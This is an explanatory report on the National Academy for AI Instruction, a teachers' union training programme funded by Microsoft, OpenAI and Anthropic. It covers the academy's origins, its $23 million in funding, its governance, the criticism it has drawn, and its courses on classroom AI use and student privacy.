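# The National Academy for AI Instruction, the teachers' union programme funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

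## Who is behind the academy and why it was founded

The National Academy for AI Instruction, based in New York City, trains American schoolteachers. Two unions founded it: the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT). Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million towards it. The unions and the companies announced the academy on 8 July 2025, with the aim of training 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten of those in American K–12 schools (kindergarten to the end of high school). Since September 2026 the academy has also been the body with which AI companies sign a contract on privacy and safety in schools.

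### Unions, districts and privacy law

The AFT is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, after the National Education Association. It has about 1.8 million members, who by its own description include nurses, university staff, school support workers and government employees as well as teachers. The UFT, the AFT's largest affiliate, has nearly 200,000 members. As sole bargaining agent for most non-supervisory educators in New York City's public schools, it negotiates their pay and conditions with the city. Randi Weingarten is president of the AFT. Michael Mulgrew, president of the UFT, also sits on the AFT's executive council.

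School districts, not the two unions, mostly decide what happens in classrooms. A district is a local public body, usually under an elected board, that runs the schools in its area. It hires the teachers, buys the software and chooses teaching materials within standards set by the state. Federal law prevents the national government from controlling the curriculum. As a result, practice on AI varies widely. The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) reports that teachers in Miami-Dade could use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Rob Weil, the AFT's director of research, policy and field programs, told the same outlet that other districts were banning AI or ignoring it. Teachers who learn to use a chatbot at the academy therefore still depend on their district to allow its use with pupils.

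Professional development is the American term for training teachers who are already in the job. School districts run much of it themselves, on days set aside in the school calendar, and buy the rest from universities, non-profit groups and companies. Teachers often need a certain number of hours to renew a state licence, and in many places extra courses raise their pay. Alex Kotran, head of the AI Education Project, told The 74 that training organisers are often unsure whether a union will let its members attend under contract rules. He said the AFT's involvement could make this training easier for district leaders to accept.

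Two federal laws set minimum protections for pupils' data. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers education records at schools that take federal money. Parents, and students once they turn 18, may inspect those records and ask for corrections, and a school generally needs written consent before releasing identifiable information from them. The main exception for software companies lets a school share records without this consent with a contractor that does the school's own work under its direct control.

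The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies rather than schools. A company that runs an online service for children under 13, or knows that it has users of that age, must tell parents what data it collects and get their consent before collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has let schools consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools*, Pennsylvania's guide for schools, makes clear that AI tools are not exempt from either law.

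### From a labour agreement to an academy

The academy grew out of a partnership on AI that had little to do with schools, which Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced on 11 December 2023. The AFL-CIO is a federation of 60 unions, including the AFT, that represents 12.5 million workers. Microsoft (2023) listed the partnership's goals as informing labour leaders and workers about AI, bringing workers' views into its development, and shaping public policy on skills. Microsoft also agreed to a neutrality framework for future organising by AFL-CIO affiliates, committing to respect employees' right to form or join unions. The AFT had a small part in the partnership. Microsoft would "explore joint opportunities" with it in career and technical education (vocational courses for students).

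By then the union had been working on AI for about a year. Weingarten dates its efforts to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The AFT's early resolution *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence* mentioned awe and apprehension in the same sentence, and cited the public statement in which heads of leading AI companies said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

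Practical guidance followed in 2024, when a task force of experienced educators wrote *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools*. The AFT launched it together with more than $200,000 in grants for projects in 11 school districts and a free online series called AI Educator Brain. The first edition had six core values, with safety and privacy first. The other five were that pupils should learn mainly from and with other people, that teachers should decide when and how a class uses technology, that new tools should narrow the gaps between pupils, that schools should strengthen democracy, and that pupils should learn responsible and balanced habits online.

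The document's nine principles come from its second edition, the AFT's *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools* (March 2025), though accounts of the academy sometimes date them to 2024. After feedback on the first edition, members added three values: students should use technology responsibly and innovatively, everyone involved in schools should share responsibility for it, and schools should attend to its environmental impact. The second edition also deals with power over school technology more than the list of principles suggests. The AFT wants practising teachers to select the technology a school buys, and the district's technology staff to check that each product complies with the law before pupils use it. It also wants schools to avoid depending too heavily on one provider. A new section covers what unions might put into their contracts.

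AFT members also passed a resolution in 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*, that committed the union to much of what the academy later took on. It calls for continuing AI training for all members and union representation wherever governments write rules for the technology, and it declares AI's effect on the workplace a mandatory subject of bargaining. It also endorses "responsible and principled" development of AI, so the union was never committed to keeping it out of schools.

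In August 2024 the union and Microsoft held a conference in Chicago, where 200 educators and school staff met software developers and AI researchers. The National Academy for AI Instruction now traces its origins to that meeting, the AFL-CIO deal and a second symposium on 24 July 2025. In the launch release, Weingarten said the early events "never reached critical mass".

The AFT's release gives two accounts of the academy's origin. It credits the first proposal to Roy Bahat, an AFT member who heads Bloomberg Beta, Bloomberg's venture capital arm, and who was to join the academy's board. It also quotes Weingarten tracing the idea to the 2023 partnership. Both accounts can be true, and Weingarten has been firm that the union made the approach. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," she told Gecker (2025), in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*.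 She first met Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about a partnership in 2023, and later contacted OpenAI so that the training could draw on any company's tools.

Weingarten, Mulgrew and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an agreement on 10 June 2025, four weeks before the public launch, according to OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025). The launch took place at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan, where hundreds of educators were attending a three-day course that included six hours on AI. The AFT presented the academy as the first partnership between a national union and technology companies. Microsoft and the AFL-CIO had made a very similar claim about their own agreement nineteen months earlier, though the AFL-CIO is a federation of unions rather than a single union.

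The AFT wrote that the academy aimed to "support" 400,000 educators over five years and so reach more than 7.2 million students, or about 18 per educator. CBS News took this to mean that 400,000 people would be trained at the New York site. OpenAI's statement suggests a looser target, met through a mixture of workshops, online courses and further centres around the country. The launch documents set no minimum, so a three-hour workshop and a long course could both count as support.

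### Use had run ahead of training

Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 American teachers in April 2025 for the Walton Family Foundation, found that 60% of teachers had used AI at work during the 2024–25 school year. Of all teachers, 32% used it at least weekly and 28% less often. Only 19% worked at a school with an AI policy.

The EdWeek Research Center, the survey arm of the trade newspaper Education Week, has asked about both use and training for several years. The figures below come from Education Week (2026) for use, and for training from Langreo (2025), in *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast*, and Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*

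| Survey | Teachers who use AI in their work | Teachers with any AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 34% | 13% |
| 2024 | 32% | 42% |
| 2025 | 61% | 50% |
| Winter 2026 | no figure | 58% |

Training was already spreading before the academy existed, with the steepest rise between 2023 and 2024. In 2025, use nearly doubled from the year before and overtook training. The 50% figure for training in 2025 comes from a survey run from late September to early November, so the share trained when the academy launched was probably between 42% and 50%.

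"Any training" can also mean very little training. Heubeck reports that in the autumn of 2025 only 14% of teachers had attended several sessions and 5% had continuing training. Pat Yongpradit of Code.org, a non-profit group that promotes computer science in schools, told Langreo that a third of teachers had been to a single session, which "could've been really basic". By the following winter, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had continuing training. Some of the remaining gap reflects a lack of interest. Early in 2026, 13% of teachers were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching, and another 24% were only slightly eager.

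KEYT, a local broadcaster, reported that 68% of teachers in the Gallup survey had received no AI training in the 2024–25 school year, and roughly half of those had taught themselves. This is worse than EdWeek's figure, probably because Gallup asked about one school year, while EdWeek's respondents could count any training they had ever attended.

The research firm RAND surveyed about 300 districts in the autumn of 2024 and found that 48% had trained teachers on AI, up from 23% of about 200 districts a year earlier (Banerji, 2025). Low-poverty districts were much more likely to have done so, at 67% against 39% of high-poverty districts, according to K-12 Dive. Based on districts' plans, RAND expected the gap to last through 2025. The academy's founders promised to give priority to high-need districts. Guidance has been slower to arrive than training. Ash and Senseman reported in *Most Teachers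 Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that when Gallup surveyed teachers again in February and March 2026, 18% had formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI and 34% had no guidance at all.

### Washington in mid-2025

The federal government wanted teachers to learn AI while it was withdrawing from education. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for AI throughout K–12 schooling and "comprehensive AI training for educators", and for discretionary grants to prioritize that training. His administration had meanwhile closed the Education Department's Office of Educational Technology, which had worked for more than thirty years to make access to technology in schools more equal. K-12 Dive reported that former department staff doubted the order could work without the office.

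The White House asked companies for help in place of a federal programme. About a week before the academy's launch, the White House announced a pledge to support AI education, signed at first by 68 businesses and non-profit organisations, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories promised resources such as funding, teaching materials, technology and expertise. Klein (2025) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* that they did not have to name an amount, and that the pledge did not specify whether materials would be free or for sale, or whether help would go to public schools, private schools or homeschooling families. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told Klein that the money for the AFT meant more because it came with a clear dollar figure. Anthropic signed the pledge in August, and by October it had more than 100 signatories.

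Two of the academy's three funders had thus signed up to the president's programme days before they stood beside Weingarten, one of his administration's fiercest opponents in education. She made that opposition part of her case. In a launch-day email to members, the AFT (2025) president wrote of the administration's hostility to public education and pointed to a new budget law that supported vouchers, which direct public support towards private schooling. The law's backers had also tried to impose a ten-year block on AI regulation. "No one is going to help us but us," she wrote. At the launch she contrasted the academy with federal cuts to school budgets, according to Catholic Online's *New $23 Million AI Academy Aims to Put Teachers in Control*.

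### The reasons each party gave

The AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025), issued on launch day, described the partnerships as a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". The union's main argument was that AI was already shaping lessons, hiring and assessment, and that if it stayed away it would have no say over privacy, jobs or the design of the tools. The launch-day answer also said that the federal government did not want the union's voice, but the version on the academy's own website omits this.

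Weingarten modelled the academy on the building trades' training centres. At the launch, she told The 74's reporter and others that employers come to the union at those centres to settle the standards of the work. On funding, she told Gecker that technology companies had deep pockets and nobody else was offering to help. A one-page overview from the AFT (2025) lists another purpose, to push back against uses of AI that threaten jobs, privacy or public trust.

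Mulgrew, speaking for the UFT, said teachers had seen many earlier programmes "weaponized against educators". He wanted teachers to be able to train their own AI and build it into lesson planning so that they would have more time for individual students.

Microsoft's Smith said in the launch release that the partnership would help teachers use AI better and let them tell technology companies how to make AI that serves children better. The next day, Microsoft (2025) presented the academy as part of Microsoft Elevate, a much larger plan to give more than $4 billion in cash and technology to schools, colleges and non-profit groups over five years and help 20 million people earn an AI credential within two years. Elevate also combines the company's donations and sales to schools in one organisation. Microsoft calls this a "non-commercial business model" and says it will put a share of the profits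 back into non-profit programmes.

OpenAI wrote that teachers should lead the conversation about AI in schools, and that AI could free them for the more human parts of the job. It cited Gallup for the claim that six in ten educators use AI and save an average of six hours a week. Gallup's figure of 5.9 hours applies only to the roughly one-third of teachers who use AI every week, and is based on their own estimates. Monthly users estimated that they save 2.9 hours. At the launch, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that AI would raise productivity and that the classroom was the best place to start spreading the gains widely.

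Anthropic said the least about the academy. Its co-founder Jack Clark, then head of policy, said in a short statement in the AFT's release that how educators first meet AI "will shape teaching for generations to come", and that the company wanted to give them the knowledge to guide students through the change. Anthropic did not mention the academy when it set out its education commitments at a White House event later that year. It listed a cybersecurity programme for school students, support for a presidential AI competition and a free AI curriculum for teachers that works with any company's system.

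## The $23 million and who controls the academy

Microsoft and OpenAI supply almost all of the academy's outside money. The amounts below come from Singer's *OpenAI and Microsoft bankroll new AI training for teachers*.

| Company | Pledge | Form | Period | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $12.5 million | funding, with no further breakdown | five years | 54.3% |
| OpenAI | $10 million | $8 million in cash, $2 million in kind | five years | 43.5% |
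| Anthropic | $500,000 | funding | first year | 2.2% |

Under the terms OpenAI published, its $2 million in kind consists of engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. The company also promised educators and course developers priority access to its technology and future education tools, credits for building classroom tools, and help connecting AI tools to the academy's learning platform and schools' own systems. The credits pay for use of OpenAI's models, so teachers who spend them will be building on the company's products.

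Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's money runs for two years or five. Five years has much better support, although the evidence comes from reporters rather than a Microsoft document. Singer gave that period on launch day, Klein described the $23 million as a combined pledge over five years, and Gecker repeated the five-year period for Microsoft in October. Microsoft's announcement of its Elevate programme, the day after the launch, named the partnership with the AFT but gave no sum or period for it. The only two-year target in that announcement concerned AI credentials.

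The total appears not to have changed since. In September 2026, Education Week (2026) still described a five-year, $23 million partnership. The academy's community page on Share My Lesson, the AFT's free website for teaching materials, gives the same figure (*National Academy for AI Instruction*). Anthropic pledged money for only the first year, so the unchanged total suggests that the company has not publicly promised more.

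The unions' own contribution is harder to establish. OpenAI listed the UFT among the academy's supporters without naming a sum. The UFT provides space in its Manhattan headquarters, and AFT staff help run the online community, but the launch documents don't give a dollar value for either.

Microsoft was already funding some of the AFT's work before the academy existed. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical dossier compiled from public sources, quotes a post from the 2024 Chicago symposium in which the union acknowledged Microsoft's financial support for "a portion of our work". The AFT did not disclose the amount.

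### About $57 a teacher

The pledges come to very little per teacher if the academy reaches its target of 400,000:

- $23 million ÷ 400,000 teachers = $57.50 each
- $21 million ÷ 400,000 teachers = $52.50 each, without OpenAI's in-kind share
- $23 million ÷ 5 years = $4.6 million a year

If Microsoft and OpenAI pay in equal annual instalments, the academy gets $5 million in its first year and $4.5 million in each of the next four. The $52.50 figure may also overstate the cash, because Elevate donates technology as well as money and Microsoft has not said how much of its $12.5 million is cash.

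Not all of the $57.50 per person can go on teaching either, because the same money has to help set up the New York site, and the AFT wants at least two more training centres. *Big Tech training teachers to prepare classrooms for AI revolution*, an Associated Press report published by The Independent, describes a three-hour AFT workshop in San Antonio with about 50 teachers. Reaching 400,000 people in groups of that size would take 8,000 workshops, with $2,875 for each if none of the money went on buildings. That could pay for a trainer, a room and some preparation, but not for months of coaching, unless most of the 400,000 take cheap online courses and leave more for the rest.

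Districts spend far more on helping their teachers improve. TNTP, a non-profit organisation that advises school systems, estimated in *The Mirage* (2015) that three large districts spent an average of nearly $18,000 per teacher per year on this. The estimate is old and covers much more than courses, but the academy's $57.50 per teacher, which has to last five years, is about 0.3% of what those districts spent in one year. The academy can add to district training but has far too little money to replace it.

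The $23 million is a small sum for the donors. Alex Kotran of the AI Education Project told The 74 that it was "a bit of a drop in the bucket" next to the companies' valuations, and "symbolic at best". Microsoft's share is about 0.3% of the $4 billion it promised through Elevate.

The dossier on the AFT's partnerships argues that the union could have paid for the academy itself. Citing the union's Labor Department filings, it reports $220 million in dues income for the year to mid-2024, a surplus of $3 million, about $18 million in cash and $60 million in investments. The academy would cost $4.6 million a year, which is about 2% of dues, or roughly $2.56 per member. That is more than the surplus, so the union would have had to cut something else, raise dues or draw on its reserves. Weingarten's point that nobody else was offering to help is fair as far as outside donors go, but the AFT chose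 to take company money rather than spend a fairly modest amount of its own.

### Who runs it

The AFT leads the academy but has published little about how. In its launch release, the union wrote that the academy would operate "under the leadership of the AFT and a coalition of public and private stakeholders". Read literally, that could give the companies a part in running it. The union's executive council was clearer two weeks later in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, which endorses "an AFT-led initiative" and treats the coalition as its supporters. The council recognised the UFT as the major founding educational partner. It also promised educators "robust representation on advisory and decision-making bodies", but did not promise them a majority or bar the donors from taking seats.

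The council adopted this resolution on 22 July 2025, six weeks after Weingarten signed the agreement with OpenAI. Its members may have seen the terms earlier, but the council's minutes are not public. Delegates to the union's 2024 convention had voted to engage with technology developers, but their resolution did not mention taking money from them.

Roy Bahat, who first proposed the academy, is the only director the AFT named at the launch. His fund invests in machine-learning start-ups, and he also teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, where he pays dues to an AFT local. Trevor Griffey, one of the academy's earliest critics, is a vice president of the same local.

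The academy's legal form is also unclear. The AFT has mentioned a board of directors, and the academy signs contracts in its own name, both of which suggest that it is a separate organisation. But its website is part of the AFT's, and its *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) calls it only "a national initiative". A separate non-profit would normally file its own annual tax return, with its income, its directors and the pay of its senior staff, whereas the finances of an AFT department would be part of the union's much larger accounts.

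### Who designs the courses and owns them

The reported terms for the courses favour the unions. The Associated Press found that educators, not the funders, design and lead the training, that it includes AI tools from several companies, and that the unions own the intellectual property. The academy says on its website that the AFT "retains full control over content and messaging".

Ownership is probably the most valuable of these terms. With it, the unions should not need a company's permission to rewrite a course, add criticism of a funder's product or keep teaching after the grants end. Weingarten said at the launch that the lessons would be "as open-source as possible" and available to people outside the union through Share My Lesson.

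*In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?* (Buyinza, 2026) reports that John Holleran, an AFT member who teaches at the academy, said the companies had no part in developing course content. Company representatives sometimes visit to answer questions and collect teachers' feedback. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum.

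All of this testimony comes from the union's side. In August 2025 the dossier criticised the AFT for publishing neither its contracts with the companies nor a full account of the money. Without those contracts, outsiders cannot check whether a funder may review materials, attach conditions to its later payments or use the academy's name in marketing. The launch release credits "leading AI experts" alongside educators with designing the programme, but does not say who employs the experts.

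### The NEA's smaller grant

The National Education Association (NEA) accepted a much smaller grant from Microsoft on similar terms. Microsoft (2025) announced it in September 2025, two months after the academy's launch.

| | AFT and UFT academy | NEA grant |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Amount | $23 million | $325,000 to start with |
| People to be trained | 400,000 over five years | 10,000 in one school year |
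| Amount per person | $57.50 | $32.50 at most |
| Form of training | workshops, online courses and a physical centre | online "microcredentials" |
| Who designs the training | educators | educators |
| Who owns the materials | the unions | the union |

A microcredential is a short online course that leads to a certificate in one skill. The NEA's $32.50 is a maximum because the grant also pays for work on policy and leadership in the union's state affiliates.

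Microsoft's gift to the academy is about 38 times its first grant to the NEA, which was $325,000, although the NEA has nearly 3 million members to the AFT's 1.8 million. Daaiyah Bilal, the NEA's senior director of education policy, told the Associated Press that the union had "tailored our partnership very surgically" and was mindful of what a technology company gains when people spread information about its products. A union can give up $325,000 without much trouble, but the AFT's building, trainers and five-year public target depend on the grants it receives.

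By taking a smaller sum, the NEA mainly avoided depending on Microsoft, but its deal still serves the company's interests. Microsoft's announcement includes opportunities for educators "to inform the development of Microsoft AI tools", much as the academy's founders promised that teachers' experience would help refine the tools.

### The case against taking the money

Critics of the funding argue that the companies sell to schools, and that teachers who train on their products will go on to use them and lead their pupils to do the same. They also argue that a union partly funded by the companies will find it harder to criticise them.

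The companies also sell to schools. Microsoft's Elevate organisation handles both donations and school sales, and OpenAI had already agreed to supply ChatGPT for some 460,000 students at California State University. Alex Sarlin, co-host of the *Edtech Insiders* podcast, called this "a land-grab moment" in an interview with The 74. He said Google already had its laptops and classroom software in schools, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly had consumer products that teachers happened to use. A national programme for teachers would therefore be worth more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to Google.

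Griffey, who lectures in labour studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Singer that the companies were making "a long-game investment" in turning young people into loyal customers. Naria Santa Lucia of Microsoft rejected this kind of reading, writing to The 74 that "This isn't about Microsoft's technology" and that the company wanted AI to be widely accessible. Her answer does not refute the objection, because a company that sells AI benefits from its wider use. The $23 million comes to about $3.20 for each of the 7.2 million pupils the academy hopes to reach, which is very cheap if even a few of them become paying customers.

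Districts usually buy the software, so a teacher's preference doesn't lead directly to a sale. But the AFT wants practising teachers to choose it, and if that happens, their familiarity with the products used in their training will matter more.

#### Do trained teachers become users?

The union's main safeguard is that the training is not tied to any one company's tools. Rob Weil of the AFT told The 74 that developers "don't get to engage with us" unless they accept this, and that the relationship "can't be about product selling". Matt Miller, a Spanish teacher in Indiana who writes books on classroom technology, had asked whether the academy would teach pedagogy or how to use a company's product. In his experience, company training "all sort of funnels back to their product".

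Early workshops give some support to both men's views. On the day before the launch, Singer watched about 200 New York teachers at a UFT session. A Microsoft presenter opened with a video featuring Minecraft, a game Microsoft owns. The teachers then tried Khanmigo, a school tool that Microsoft has supported, and Microsoft's own Copilot. This was close to what Miller described. Teachers at the later San Antonio workshop used a broader range of tools, adding ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a tool called Colorín Colorado to Copilot and Khanmigo. Google is not one of the academy's funders. An OpenAI employee attended the workshop, and Associated Press photo captions described it as a Microsoft event.

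The range of tools answers the charge of favouring one supplier but does much less to answer the charge of favouring AI, since a course can compare five chatbots fairly without addressing whether the lesson needed one. Audrey Watters, a long-standing critic of educational technology, called the academy a "storefront" and argued that by joining with the companies the AFT was implicitly endorsing their products. Benjamin Riley, founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, wanted the union to help teachers understand how children learn instead, and doubted that its members were asking for AI training.

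Some teachers leave these sessions won over by AI. Celeste Simone, who teaches English learners in San Antonio, told the Associated Press that she did not think she could go back to her old way of working. At an academy workshop in May 2026, Shen (2026) found other teachers who saw promise in AI for planning lessons but worried that it would weaken pupils' critical thinking. A few interviews cannot establish how many teachers change their habits or which products they adopt. But they show that teachers can take the training and stay sceptical, which would be surprising if the training were simply a sales pitch.

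The AFT also says that it endorses no company, but this is harder to reconcile with two of its later decisions. The academy's community page offers "tools and learning paths" from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the union's own courses. The academy also now offers AI companies a privacy and safety standard that it describes as "a seal of excellence". The first two signatories, Microsoft and Anthropic, are both funders. The seal is more than a reward for donors, because it is open to other companies and comes with obligations, but it is still a recommendation that a company can show to a school district.

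#### What the companies learn from teachers

Besides sales, the companies may gain information from teachers. A critic quoted in Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) asked "Who's training who?" and thought that teachers explaining how they would use a tool were giving its maker "a wealth of information". The union does not deny this exchange. It worked with the companies partly to have a say in the design of the tools, and the launch release promised "feedback cycles" to refine them.

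The benefits to the union and the companies partly overlap. Whether teachers get a fair deal depends on what the companies do with their feedback. The union gains influence it could not easily have had from outside if the companies change a product because teachers found it harmful. But if the companies mainly learn how to make the product more attractive to schools, teachers have done unpaid market research. The reported terms give the unions ownership of the courses but do not cover the feedback.

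#### Can the union still criticise its funders?

The critics' evidence is weakest on this point. In May 2026, Weingarten called for a ban on AI tools for elementary pupils and a tax on large technology companies. A union afraid of its donors would be unlikely to do this with most of their five-year funding still to come. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Weingarten also complained that AI companies had been slow to sign up to the academy's safety standard because they would have to change their products.

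Public speeches are the easiest thing to check, though, and perhaps the least likely place for a donor's influence to appear. That influence could also affect which topics a course leaves out or how hard the union bargains. The question of bargaining became practical when the academy negotiated the standard with the companies that fund it. *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile far-left article on the World Socialist Web Site, emphasises that Microsoft is both funder and signatory, which is true. The AFT (2026) described "months of intense negotiations" before Microsoft signed in September, and Anthropic, by far the smallest donor, took until November (AFT, 2026). The slow bargaining suggests that the money did not make the negotiations easy for either side, but only the terms of the standard can show who gave way.

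In its May 2026 plan, the AFT comes close to conceding the critics' principle by calling for the federal government to develop teacher training that is independent of AI developers. Weingarten would presumably reply that no such training exists yet and that teachers need help now, but the union's own academy lacks the independence it wants from federal training.

The AFT has cut ties with a large donor before. It took money from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then stopped because members distrusted the foundation's approach to education reform. Those grants totalled more than $7.3 million according to the dossier, and almost $11 million according to *An Uncomfortable Union* (Cherkin and Champney, 2026). Cherkin and Champney compare the academy to a tobacco company funding courses on nicotine addiction, and want teachers to make the union break with the academy's funders too.

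Leaving would be harder this time because the pledges are two to three times as large as the Gates grants, depending on which total is right, and they support a permanent institution. The executive council's resolution commits the AFT to finding "sustainable funding" from a broader base, which would make the academy less dependent on any one company. More than a year later, the academy's community page still names only Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners besides the two unions.

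## What teachers are taught and how many have been trained

The academy offers free training at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan, at workshops elsewhere in the country, and online. Most of the training is short, and the sessions with a published length run from one to six hours. Subjects range from writing instructions for a chatbot to planning mathematics lessons in which pupils still do the hard part themselves. The unions often repeat the target of 400,000 teachers, but in their main accounts of the academy they don't say how many they have trained so far.

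### From enrolment to credit

The Manhattan site is at 52 Broadway. In its launch-day overview, the AFT described a training hub, an "innovation lab" and a centre for policy resources, and K-12 Dive reported that a flagship campus would open in autumn 2025. The space was still under construction after the summer, according to *AI academy launches*, an article in the UFT's newspaper, New York Teacher. The academy could start teaching soon after the launch because it planned to run its autumn courses through the UFT Teacher Center, the union's existing training service.

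In-person sessions mainly serve teachers who live nearby. The academy's enrolment page, AFT's *Courses*, lists them at the UFT's headquarters or with the AFT's state affiliates. Members from elsewhere may attend but must pay for their own travel and lodging. For teachers in districts without a workshop, the academy is therefore mostly online courses and webinars.

Training is free for all AFT members. K-12 Dive reported at the launch that the academy would begin with members who work in K–12 schools and later open to all educators. The academy's community on Share My Lesson is already open to classroom assistants, college lecturers and other school staff as well as teachers, and requires no previous experience of AI. A headcount that included all these people would overstate the number of teachers.

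Teachers register online for one-hour webinars and earn one hour of professional development credit for each one they attend. In New York, the UFT also offers courses that count towards Continuing Teacher and Leader Education. The state requires teachers with a professional certificate to complete 100 hours of this training every five years.

The UFT also offers five badges, each a credential in one subject: writing prompts for lesson design, supporting pupils who are still learning English, ethics and safety, equity and access, and critical thinking. New York Teacher had reported plans for microcredentials and a "minicertification", and the badges look like a first step towards them. The UFT's page on the academy does not list the hours a badge takes or the work a teacher must hand in, so it is hard to tell how much a badge shows beyond attendance.

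Most of the trainers are teachers. Kathy Torregrossa, who coordinates mentoring in the public schools of Cranston, Rhode Island, took part in the summer 2025 workshops in New York and led the one in San Antonio. The academy's director, Vincent Pilato, said in 2025 that the Teacher Center's coaches would study AI that autumn and pass on what they learned in more than 200 schools.

The AFT and one of its funders, Anthropic, have since jointly written a module for people who will train others. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Launches AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* describes the module as independent of any one company's model. The academy instructor John Holleran said the companies had no part in developing the academy's courses, and the module doesn't contradict him because Anthropic offers it alongside its own product for teachers.

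### What the courses cover

The first workshops, in the summer of 2025, covered the basics. Teachers tried Copilot, Khanmigo and MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. They practised writing prompts (the instructions a user types into a chatbot) and discussed the ethics of using AI. Samantha Fisher, a product manager at Microsoft, told them that a good prompt works on any platform and that they were "learning processes, not programs". Torregrossa described how AI can rewrite a text for several reading levels so that a mixed-ability class can study the same material.

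By about May 2026 the UFT had offered more than 20 courses that carry state credit. It names four of them:

- *AI Basics for Educators*, an introduction for beginners
- *Empowering Voices*, on helping pupils who are still learning English to do work at their grade level
- *Empowering Every Learner*, on using AI in special education
- *The Thinking Classroom*, on critical thinking and what the course calls "cognitive offloading"

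Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. It saves effort, which is useful for a teacher formatting a worksheet but a problem for a pupil learning to write an essay. The academy has given this problem more attention over time. AFT's *Teachers News* (2026) reported in May that the academy's teachers were redesigning lessons so that pupils still had to find their own answers.

Linda Noble, who teaches at Brooklyn College Academy, gave an example at a public panel that June. She had used a chatbot to develop an exercise in which her students played diplomats negotiating during the Second World War. Buyinza describes a photograph of the students talking to one another at a table.

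Three webinars in late 2026 apply the same idea to mathematics, and in each the teacher uses AI for planning:

- Share My Lesson's *Opening the Door*, on 12 November, dealt with pupils who can't get started on a demanding problem. Teachers would use AI to predict what might stop them and to plan help that leaves the mathematics just as hard.
- Share My Lesson's *Plan the Support, Preserve the Struggle*, on 3 December, covered help during the task. AI generates possible supports, and the teacher examines and improves them before the lesson.
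- Share My Lesson's *Making Thinking Visible*, due on 15 December, is about class discussion. AI suggests strategies that pupils might use and questions that would make them compare their reasoning, but the conversation itself stays unscripted.

Before a class compares 3/8 with 2/5, a teacher could ask a chatbot for the most likely wrong approaches, such as picking the fraction with the larger numbers, and prepare a question for each one. Many teachers do this without AI, but a chatbot gives a less experienced teacher a quick first list to check.

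These webinars partly address Benjamin Riley's complaint that the union should be helping teachers understand how children learn. They cover a familiar teaching problem, how much to help a pupil who is stuck, with AI as one way to prepare for it. The descriptions are advance publicity, so we can't judge from them how well an hour online covers so much.

### A session on building agents

*Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) reports on an academy session in New York on 18 March 2026, where about 50 teachers met to learn to build AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. An agent can store standing instructions and a chosen set of sources, so teachers don't have to explain their class again each time they ask for a lesson plan, as they would with an ordinary chatbot.

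The participants planned or built agents for jobs they already had:

- Jing Liang Guan, a science teacher in Brooklyn, was interested in a tool that would test his lessons for missing content and confusing wording.
- Lois Torres, a preschool classroom assistant, wanted quick alternatives for when a lesson or a way of handling behaviour isn't working.
- Yasheema Cook, who teaches 12th graders with autism, intellectual disabilities and other needs, was developing agents to write and monitor individualized education programs, the plans that federal law requires for pupils in special education. She also wanted to use her students' daily progress to adjust lessons over the week.
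- Other teachers made agents that write letters to parents about subjects from field trips to discipline. The letters followed district and union guidance and suggested next steps.

Seth Reznik, a team lead at Microsoft Elevate, explained that an agent is less likely to invent facts or give shallow or outdated advice if a teacher narrows the information it draws on. The teachers likewise found that agents did best with clear rules, a set tone and specific sources that the teacher trusted. Agents can still make mistakes, however, so a teacher still needs to read a letter home about a child's behaviour carefully before sending it.

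Privacy was a harder problem because Cook and others wanted to give an agent enough detail about a pupil's disability to get useful help, but each extra detail made the pupil easier to identify. New York City had not yet released the formal guidance it had planned for that month, and the teachers said it was often unclear which data could identify a student in a given tool. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in Queens, was worried about data privacy and had switched from ChatGPT to Claude the month before, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for domestic surveillance. That refusal is weak evidence of how the company handles school records, but she had little other information.

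Some experts also saw a drawback in the letter-writing agents. The agent learns details about families and copies a teacher's style from real letters, so the teacher may remember less about those families, another example of cognitive offloading, this time by the teacher.

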